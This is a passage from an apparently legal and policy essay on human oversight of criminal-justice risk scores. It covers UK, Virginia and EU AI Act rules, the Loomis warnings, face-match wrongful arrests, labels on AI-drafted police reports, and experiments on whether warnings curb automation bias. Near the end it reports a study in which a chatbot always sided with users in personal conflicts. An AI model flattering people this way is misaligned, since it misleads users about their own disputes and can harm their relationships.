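The reasoning probably extends to a score that one body produces and another almost always follows, but probably not to one that a judge weighs against other evidence and often rejects. Where it applies, a state could still authorise the scoring by law, provided it gave people ways to obtain human intervention, state their case and challenge the result.

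### The UK's 2025 reform

UK law used to follow the EU pattern. Law enforcement bodies could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it, according to *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

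The new sections put the regulators' reading of "solely" into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Risk scoring is a form of profiling, so this makes it harder to defend a decision that rests almost entirely on a risk score. The Act doesn't mention authority, competence, time or information.

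The definition is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", but meeting it now has milder consequences. Sergeant Hill's decision would still count as solely automated, but that alone would no longer make it unlawful under these sections. Hill's force would have to tell the man about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old kind of restriction now applies only to decisions that involve sensitive data, such as race, religion or health. Those decisions need explicit consent or legal authority. Sensitive data does not include criminal records, so the restriction probably would not apply to a score built from age and convictions. Other laws may still require an officer to take the decision personally.

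Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to the parallel change in the UK's general data protection rules. It told Parliament that, except where special category data was used, the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

Police can also withhold the safeguards when they need to, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. For a man held overnight, the reconsideration could easily come after his release.

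Ministers may also make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require enough time and information for a proper review, or to declare that a quick check is enough.

### Virginia's human decision-maker

Virginia's legislature considered a stricter rule in 2025 and ended up with a weaker one. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that it aimed to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools". Its central requirement changed twice:

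| Version | Requirement | Would a signature like Hill's comply? |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | A qualified person must review and approve the output, and record why they accepted, changed or rejected it | No |
| As first passed | No decision "solely on the basis of" an AI recommendation or prediction | Probably not |
| Final law | No decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" | Probably |

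The first row comes from the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) and the second from the version that legislators sent to the governor, *HB 1642* (2025). The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports that Governor Glenn Youngkin returned that version and recommended requiring human oversight. The final law took effect on 1 July 2025.

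The change of wording matters because a defendant could have argued, under the version first passed, that an official who read only the score had decided "solely on the basis of" it. Under the final wording, the state can reply that a human was involved.

Defendants have one counter-argument, which is that the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) also requires the judicial officer or other official responsible for a decision to make it. A court could hold that an official who approves a recommendation unread hasn't made the decision. But the statute contains no test of meaningful involvement and permits only those challenges to an AI output that other law already allows.

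The Virginia law is otherwise broad. It covers decisions from pretrial detention and prosecution to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation, and it applies to any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data to produce recommendations or predictions. That should include simple risk scores as well as machine learning.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems as well as decisions. It sorts AI systems by how they are meant to be used, prohibits a few uses and imposes detailed duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The main categories in criminal justice are:

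| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Prohibited |
| Estimating the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, not solely from profiling | High-risk |
| Assessing the reliability of evidence for law enforcement | High-risk |
| Profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime | High-risk |
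| Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts | High-risk |
| Purely administrative court work, such as anonymising judgments | Not high-risk |

The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The word "solely" therefore also helps separate prohibited uses from high-risk ones.

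Whether human involvement is meaningful matters less once a use of AI is on the EU's high-risk list. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. A police force therefore couldn't escape the duties on high-risk systems by having an officer review the output. Some systems on the list can qualify for an exemption, but not those that profile people, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

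"Law enforcement" also covers more than the police. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, include authorities that carry out criminal penalties, which should mean prisons and probation services are included. Judges are less clearly covered. The law enforcement category should apply when a probation service supplies a reoffending score, but if a court runs the tool itself, its lawyers might argue that predicting someone's behaviour isn't the same as interpreting facts or law.

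The Act may not cover simple scores at all, however much they influence a judge. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, but a points table like the PSA applies rules that people have already fixed.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a police force does with software it has bought. An authority that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer.

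*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to stay aware of automation bias and to interpret and overrule outputs. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

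Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division is poorly suited to the causes of automation bias, because the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider while many of those causes lie in the deployer's organisation. In Hill's case, for example, the software company could have designed a clear screen with a prominent "disagree" button, but the force decided that Hill would have 40 seconds and need an inspector's approval. Article 26(2) gives a court some basis for criticising those arrangements, though it sets no minimum review time.

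None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight bodies. The postponement does not cover the prohibitions, and the ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2025.

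Many existing tools will have even longer to comply. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that introduces a risk tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. Until then, the main EU-level limit on how its officers use the scores will be Article 11, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

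## Duties to warn decision-makers, and whether warnings work

An official with the time, training and authority to disagree with a risk score may still go along with it. The first safeguard Fair Trials proposed is a warning about the tool's risks, which costs little and is easy to write into a rule. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered such a warning in 2016, four years before Fair Trials made its proposal. Researchers have since tested that court's warnings on members of the public, with discouraging results.

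### Four kinds of warning

Lawyers use the word "warning" for several different things:

| Kind of warning | Example | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|
| About the tool | "Police did not rearrest 46 of every 100 people rated high-risk." | Give all of the tool's scores less weight |
| About this output | "Two of this man's answers contradict his record." | Check this score or set it aside |
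| About the reader | "People tend to agree with automated advice." | Look for contrary information before deciding |
| Limit on use | "Do not use this score to decide whether to imprison." | Leave the score out of that decision |

A general warning about the tool is the same on every report, so it can't help an official tell a sound score from a bad one. At best, it makes the official trust every score less. Suppose a tool recommends detention in 100 cases, and the evidence on file supports 60 of the recommendations and contradicts 40. A judge who follows 80% of each group over-relies on the tool in 32 cases. If a general warning leads the judge to follow only 60% of each group, over-reliance falls to 24 cases, but the judge now rejects 24 sound recommendations instead of 12. A warning that appeared only on doubtful scores could reduce over-reliance without causing the judge to reject more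 sound recommendations.

### State v. Loomis

In early 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but admitted driving the car later that evening. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

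The judge received a presentence report, which gives the court background on the offender, with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report contained a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*.

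Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that courts didn't know whether it compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

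The case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, whose opinion in *State v. Loomis* (2016) deals with three claims. All were based on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty.

Loomis first argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that this violated a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in the COMPAS report and dispute the resulting score. This answers only part of the complaint, because a defendant can use the printed answers to show that a recorded arrest was someone else's, but not that the formula gives arrests too much weight.

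Loomis also argued that a score based on group data had denied him the right to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by COMPAS might violate that right, but thought a score could help a judge who weighed it with other factors.

Third, Loomis claimed that COMPAS unfairly took gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so. The court held that including gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

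All seven justices voted to uphold the sentence. Wisconsin judges could still consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but could not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. A score also could not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

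The court then ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment list these limits and give five warnings:

1. The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores.
2. The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
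4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. The state's corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The justices expected this list to change. For example, if someone completed a Wisconsin study, the fourth warning would have to be removed or rewritten to include the results.

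The limits on use are difficult to apply. Judges may use COMPAS to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, but not to determine whether to imprison them. In many cases these are the same decision, because a judge who concludes that someone can't live safely in the community will usually send that person to prison.

The case is also poor evidence that warnings work. The sentencing judge had a report with a warning that scores were not meant to decide who goes to prison, but still cited the scores when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court treated that warning as a sign that the judge had understood the limits, and accepted the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. That may well be true, but the judge gave the assurance while defending the sentence, and it can't be tested because the hearing can't be rerun without the score.

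Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that the court praised risk assessments for promoting better outcomes but upheld this sentence because the assessment had not affected it. These positions are hard to combine into a general rule. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases a judge could not give the assurance given here, that the score had no effect.

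Two justices wrote separately about what judges should do with a score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges could "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The majority had refused a brief from Northpointe even though, she wrote, the "court needed all the help it could get."

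### What the five warnings leave out

None of the five warnings contains an error rate. A judge learns that studies have "raised questions" about race, but not how large a gap ProPublica found. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that judges cannot adjust for a weakness without knowing how serious it is. A judge could comply by reading the list and then either ignoring the score or discounting it only slightly.

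According to the comment, better-informed scepticism would probably not be enough, because judges also face pressure to use the tools. Professional bodies endorse them and some states require them. A high risk score may also act as an anchor. In the week of the ruling, the law professor Danielle Citron similarly said that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction", according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). If she is right, a warning could make a judge suspicious of COMPAS and still leave the sentence unchanged.

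The court had some excuse for being vague, because no Wisconsin study existed and studies from elsewhere had conflicting results. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, but the final report in 2010 described it as reliable. According to the opinion, the 2010 report also found that the general scale met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence scale did not. A sentencing judge could have used this finding, but the justices left it out of the warnings.

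Here is how a warning with error rates might read, using the ProPublica figures from Broward County, Florida:

> COMPAS rates this person as high-risk for violence. In one Florida county, about 20 of every 100 people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime faced a violent charge within two years. Among people there who faced no new charge, the general COMPAS scale had marked about 45 of every 100 black defendants as likely to reoffend, compared with 24 of every 100 white defendants. These rates may differ in this state. The violence score already includes age, age at first arrest and history of violence, so considering them separately would count them twice.

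This wording replaces the label "high-risk" with a number, so judges largely don't have to decide how far to discount the score. A judge who would refuse probation to someone at high risk of violence might think differently about a risk of 20 in 100. The wording's last sentence addresses double counting, which seems to have led participants in Green and Chen's experiment to raise their estimates too far.

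Error rates are easy to misread, however. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the Wisconsin warnings give defendants no real protection, and cites the ProPublica investigation in support. She writes that 47.7% of white offenders labelled low-risk went on to reoffend. In fact, 47.7% is the share of white reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled low-risk. Of the white defendants labelled low-risk, about 29% reoffended, according to the counts ProPublica published. If this mistake can appear in a law journal, a busy judge can make it too, so a warning that gives a figure out of 100 people should state which group those 100 belong to.

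### Labels on face matches

Police face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs and returns the faces that look most similar. Many American police agencies label the result "an investigative lead only", meaning officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The label limits how officers may use a match but includes no information about the match's accuracy.

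Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit shows how officers can appear to follow a warning and still defeat its purpose. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in 2020, in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. The Michigan State Police ran a still from a security video of a watch theft through facial recognition software, which matched it to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. They sent the match to Detroit police with a notice in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for arrest. Detectives then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

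The detectives had found something besides the match, as the label seemed to require, but the line-up was hardly independent evidence. The software had searched a large database for a man who looked like the thief, so anyone comparing the photographs with the video was likely to choose the same man.

Detroit agreed to a more precise rule when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may not arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo line-up. This rule is more useful than "lead only" because it identifies the shortcut officers had taken.

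Police have arrested others the same way they arrested Williams. In *Arrested by AI*, published in January 2025, the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the department's own policy required officers to find such evidence. The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests. These cases show that a clearly worded label, even in capital letters, doesn't always stop officers from making an arrest without independent evidence. They can't show how often officers disregard the label, because reporters usually learn about a match only when something has gone wrong.

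### Labels on AI-drafted police reports

Police have also begun to use AI to write reports, often from body-camera recordings. Prosecutors and judges then depend on these reports in their own decisions. In 2025, Utah and California passed laws requiring AI-written police reports to be labelled.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first law of its kind, requires a disclaimer on any police report or other law enforcement record wholly or partly created by generative AI. According to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*, the author must also certify that the record is accurate, and the law took effect on 7 May 2025. The Utah Legislature's text of a 2026 bill to amend the law kept both requirements.

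California's law is more detailed. It passed on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. AWAttorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law applies when AI drafts the narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, the report must name each AI program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must also sign it to verify its contents.

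The bill's sponsor, Senator Jesse Arreguín, was worried about invented details. "AI hallucinations happen at significant rates," he said in his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. Yet the compulsory sentence does not include those rates or identify which parts of the report the AI wrote. A prosecutor who reads "fully or in part" can't tell whether the software invented a description of the suspect or only corrected the officer's grammar. If most reports eventually carry the sentence, it will provide very little information.

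The record-keeping rules may therefore do more good than the label. The law firm LCW says the software must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI, who edited the text and which video it drew on. Agencies must keep at least the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer could compare that draft with the recording and find errors the officer failed to correct. The label would still be useful because it lets the lawyer know there is a draft to request.

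### The AI Act's duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article doesn't specify how the provider should do this. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

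Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think they can meet the duty to warn by printing "Beware of automation bias" in the manual. They argue that the law requires more, because Article 14 as a whole demands that people can oversee the system "effectively". A provider that never checks whether its notice had any effect can't know whether oversight is effective, so they conclude that the provider must take measures that make automation bias less likely in practice.

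Legislators could have written "prevent over-reliance" but chose "remain aware", which counts to some extent against reading the duty as one of prevention. They may have done so because, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge, psychologists are still unsure how to cure automation bias. But a notice alone would be a strange way to meet the standard of effectiveness, because psychologists understand the bias mainly as a problem of attention, which depends on things like tiredness, workload and screen design. If a custody sergeant has only 40 seconds for each decision, a warning about the bias would not give them more time.

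Laux and Ruschemeier look for better ideas in American efforts to counter racial and gender bias in court. These include putting reminders into the software that officials use, slowing down decisions, simplifying tasks and keeping records that could reveal a pattern. They want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research, so that providers have to keep up with what works.

They also warn that such measures can go too far and teach people to reject good outputs. In criminal justice, whether this excess caution is harmful depends on what the output recommends. A notice about automation bias applies to scores that favour release as well as those that favour detention, so an officer who has learned to distrust a tool may also distrust a score that favours release.

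### An experiment on the Wisconsin warnings

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the Wisconsin warnings change decisions. The participants were 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience. They decided whether to grant bail in fifty real past cases, with a computer's prediction to advise them. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years, so they could check whether the warnings helped participants identify them.

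The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and how confident they were in those estimates. They did not change the bail decisions, and participants became no better at identifying the people who reoffended. Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment describes several variations:

| Variation | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | None found |
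| Warnings in plain language | None found |
| Added information about the tool's low accuracy | None found |
| The court's warnings, with no decision before seeing the prediction | None found |
| More cases involving violent crime | None found |
| Feedback on results and payment for correct answers | Small and only weakly significant |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, but especially when it was closer to the truth |

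The accuracy variation counts against the warning drafted above, since participants who learned that the predictions were often wrong made much the same decisions as everyone else. The last row is worse, because a warning that was strong enough to change decisions led participants to reject advice they should have accepted. It made them more suspicious but no better at recognising mistakes.

A warning can change someone's estimate without changing their decision, possibly because a bail decision has only two outcomes. If a participant would detain anyone with a risk above 50%, a warning that lowers an estimate from 70% to 62% has no effect on the decision. It matters only for defendants close to the participant's cut-off. The warnings may have changed people's beliefs as intended, but by too little to change many outcomes.

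Participants may also have relied too little on the scores for warnings to make much difference. In the earlier experiment reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), computer advice rarely changed people's predictions. Participants in that experiment read with every case that the program was right about 68% of defendants. The null result therefore doesn't show that warnings would fail in an office where staff follow the tool almost every time.

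In the 2019 experiment, paying participants for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. This supports the *Harvard Law Review* comment's point about institutional pressure, which a warning does not remove.

### Would judges respond differently?

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that real judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in the communities they serve, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. With lay participants, they can more safely assume that random assignment evens out such differences. This is a good reason to use lay participants to study how advice affects people in general, but such studies don't show how a judge would react to a warning from a higher court.

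Judges may take the Wisconsin warnings more seriously than participants in an experiment, who lose nothing by ignoring them. The limits that come with the warnings are binding, and a judge who ignores them risks a successful appeal. Judges also have to explain their sentences, and having to name independent grounds may make them think harder about the score. But a judge could see the warnings in hundreds of reports, whereas a participant reads them during one experiment.

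The type of decision matters too. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested bail decisions, but the Wisconsin court was considering sentencing, where a judge can adjust a prison term by a few months. A small change in estimated risk that would rarely reverse a bail decision might still shorten a sentence, and the experiment can't rule out that benefit. The benefit would be awkward for the court, though, because judges aren't supposed to use the score to set the length of a sentence at all.

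The most relevant evidence on judges concerns information other than AI output. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave American judges hypothetical cases for their 2005 paper *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* The judges had trouble disregarding several things the law required them to ignore, including a settlement demand, a lawyer-client conversation, and a plaintiff's criminal record. They were better at disregarding a confession that police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer.

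A COMPAS score is probably more like the settlement demand than the confession. Judges are very familiar with the rule against using such confessions, and they follow it by excluding the evidence altogether. Under the Wisconsin rule, they must keep the score in mind when considering supervision but not let it determine whether the person goes to prison. That seems harder than ignoring the score entirely, and judges in the 2005 study could not always ignore other kinds of information.

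A more recent experiment found a similar gap between what people think of an AI system and how it affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation that disclosed that the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or added that this could harm their relationships.

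The bare disclosure had no detectable effect. The stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

The labels' effects on perceptions and beliefs may differ less than the title suggests. The strongest label reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by a statistically significant 0.11 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right by a non-significant 0.09. Because these effects are nearly the same size, the study doesn't firmly establish that the labels changed perceptions more than beliefs, though it shows they had at most small effects on either. A chatbot flattering someone about a quarrel is also very different from a tool scoring a stranger's risk. Still, the bare disclosure, which had no effect, closely resembles the sentence California requires on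 police reports.

### Repeated warnings and warnings about one case

Fair Trials feared that judges would stop noticing a warning they saw every day. The best evidence for this comes from hospitals and clinics, where software interrupts doctors with alerts about drugs or tests. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same appointment, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

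Many alerts don't apply to the patient being treated, so doctors are sensible to skip those, but they risk also skipping one that matters. The Wisconsin warnings have the same weakness. They appear on every COMPAS report, including those where the score is reasonable, so a judge who has already read them many times learns nothing new from them about the next case.

Evidence about repeated AI disclaimers is much weaker. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine or AI, with a disclaimer in different positions or none. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar suggests that participants had stopped noticing such messages, but the experiment did not measure whether their attention declined with repetition. The self-reports are also hard to trust, because people who saw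 no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly the same as people who saw one.

Warnings about individual outputs should lose less of their effect through repetition, because they would appear only when there was something to check. They can also show the official where to look. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested one version of this idea in a 2020 paper on AI confidence and trust. Participants predicted people's incomes with help from an AI system, and some saw the system's confidence in each case. These participants followed the system more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, which is what a good warning should achieve. But their predictions did not become more accurate overall. The researchers suggest that improving accuracy depends on whether people know something that the AI doesn't. A judge who has heard from the defendant and both lawyers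 might do better than a participant with the same few facts as the AI.

A risk score is often already an estimate of probability, so adding a second percentage for the tool's confidence in that estimate would probably confuse people. A more practical warning would flag a specific reason for doubt, such as missing records, contradictory answers or a total just above a cut-off.

According to Freeman, COMPAS already runs three tests for defensive, careless or inconsistent answers, which flag the 5% to 10% of people whose answers look most suspect. The five Wisconsin warnings don't mention these flags. If staff had to print the flags and the doubtful answers beside the score, the judge could ask the defendant about those answers.

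The PSA could have a similar flag for borderline scores. In the earlier example, a 22-year-old scored 5 for new arrests and would have scored 4 at 23. If police arrested him a month before his 23rd birthday, court staff could add a note that his score would have been lower a month later. With COMPAS, they would have to depend on the company to identify such cases.

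## Outputs that officials can understand

Fair Trials asked for intelligible outputs as well as warnings because a bare number gives an official little to check. For example, a judge who sees that a pending charge added three of a defendant's seven points can ask whether that charge still stands.

The proposal assumes that officials who understand a score will scrutinise it. Experiments support this assumption less than one might expect, partly because "understand" can mean several things.

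### Transparency, interpretability, explainability and intelligibility

A tool is transparent if people can inspect its workings, such as its formula, code and data. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from the recorded facts to the result. It is explainable if someone can show afterwards, usually with separate software, why it gave a particular result. An output is intelligible if the person reading it understands its meaning, basis and likely error well enough to disagree with it.

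A tool can have one of these qualities without the others. COMPAS is probably interpretable, since outsiders came close to reproducing it with a simple linear formula, but it isn't transparent because the company keeps the weights secret. A police force could make a machine-learning model fully transparent by publishing every line of it, yet no officer could follow it. Intelligibility also depends on the reader, so a table of regression coefficients may be intelligible to a statistician but useless to a custody sergeant.

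Fair Trials distinguishes tools that are "black boxes" because their owners conceal them from tools that are too complicated for most people to understand. It accepts that explainability and intelligibility are "highly subjective concepts", which makes them awkward to put into a statute.

Transparency can still do a lot of good when officials ignore it, because outsiders can examine the system. Dutch police built their Crime Anticipation System in-house and made its indicators public. One indicator counted residents of an area with a "non-Western" background. The police removed that indicator in 2017, and Fair Trials says the system's openness made the problem easy to detect. Public scrutiny succeeded in this case, but that doesn't show that officers using the system had questioned its forecasts.

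### A PSA score from record to failure rate

To disagree sensibly with a score, an official needs to know what it predicts, what "high" means as a probability, how often it is wrong, which facts raised or lowered it, and what it leaves out. The PSA is a good test case because the points it assigns are public.

Suppose police arrest a 34-year-old man for battery, which counts as a violent offence. He has a shoplifting charge pending and two misdemeanour convictions, one of them for an assault that led to a short jail sentence. He missed one court hearing last year and another six years ago. Using the point tables from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, his three totals are:

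| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 34 | Not used | 0 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | Not used | Not used | 2 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of them violent | Not used | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | Not used |
| One missed hearing before that | 1 | Not used | Not used |
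| Earlier jail sentence | Not used | 2 | Not used |
| Total points | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Output | Score of 5 out of 6 | Score of 5 out of 6 | Violence flag |

The developers rounded the points to small whole numbers to make scoring easier, which lost some precision. A Stanford Law School (2019) fact sheet on the PSA quotes one of the developers, Christopher Lowenkamp, as saying that the weights came from odds ratios, which measure how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome.

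So far, the judge knows which facts drove the scores but not what a 5 means. For that, the judge needs to know what happened to other people with the same score. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, provide this for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. Their report gives success rates, which I have turned round here to show failures:

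| This man's output | Failure rate with this output | Failure rate with the lowest output |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 for missing court | 50.0% failed to appear | 10.0% |
| Score of 5 for new arrest | 34.0% had a new arrest or charge | 8.0% |
| Violence flag | 12.7% had a new violent arrest or charge | 4.7% (no flag) |

A man with two 5s and a violence flag seems unlikely to hurt anybody, but a judge might well assume that he probably will. About 87 of every 100 flagged people had no new violent arrest or charge, and 66 of every 100 people with a 5 for new arrests had no new arrest or charge of any kind. The tool counts an arrest even if the police only issue a citation, so some of the other 34 may have done nothing very serious.

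The published rates imply that the flag also misses about seven in ten of the people who had a new violent arrest or charge, because unflagged people greatly outnumber flagged ones. A judge who relaxes when there is no flag is therefore also mistaken, though less so, since violence was rare among unflagged people.

Each one-point increase in a risk score may not mean the same increase in risk. In New Mexico, the rate of failure to appear in court rose from 36.7% at a score of 4 to 50.0% at 5, but only to 51.5% at 6. In a study of McLean County, Illinois, the Access to Justice Lab (2025) also found weak evidence that one-level increases on this scale did not correspond to similar increases in failure to appear. A judge who treats a 6 as much worse than a 5 would have little support from New Mexico's data.

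These rates also vary by place. In the New Mexico study, 35.0% of people in one district failed to appear, compared with 21.1% in the other. In Pierce County, Washington, the rate was 32.5%, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. In Vermont, Joy (2023) found a recorded rate of only 11% among people charged with felonies. Joy concluded that the PSA could not accurately predict who would fail to appear there and advised the state not to adopt it. A national figure printed beside each score could therefore mislead a judge about local defendants. Even local figures describe only people whom courts released, many of them under supervision that may have prevented some failures to appear.

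Finally, the judge needs a list of what the tool doesn't consider. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research notes that judges usually have other information, including the strength of the evidence and the person's family ties, work, housing, mental health and drug use. None of these is among the PSA's nine factors. If this man has just started a job and moved in with his sister, the judge can reasonably give that some weight. If the prosecutor says he deserves extra caution because he missed a hearing last year, the judge should remember that the scores already include it.

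People who know the points can also spot errors. Suppose the man's lawyer shows that the court dismissed the shoplifting charge before this arrest. His totals fall from 5, 8 and 5 to 4, 5 and 4, so both scores drop to 4, although the flag remains. Fair Trials hoped for this kind of scrutiny, which requires only addition.

How much of this the judge sees depends on the report. The PSA's terms of use, set out by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022), require reports to show the result for each of the nine factors as well as the three separate outputs. A sample report from Fresno County also gives success rates of 89% for a missed-court score of 1 and 85% for a new-arrest score of 2. Without figures like these, the judge has to guess how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, even when the tool is unusually open.

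### A secret formula and a forest of decision trees

The same five questions are harder to answer for COMPAS and for HART, the Durham police's former machine-learning tool:

| What the official needs to know | COMPAS | HART |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | New offences, in general or violent | Arrest data, presented as a forecast of offending within two years |
| What "high" means | Roughly the top 30% of a norm group | The model predicts a serious offence |
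| How often it errs | Varies; police in New York did not rearrest 46% of the high-risk group | Developers deliberately made false "high" ratings more likely |
| Which facts drove it | The company names some but keeps the weights secret | 34 predictors in combination |
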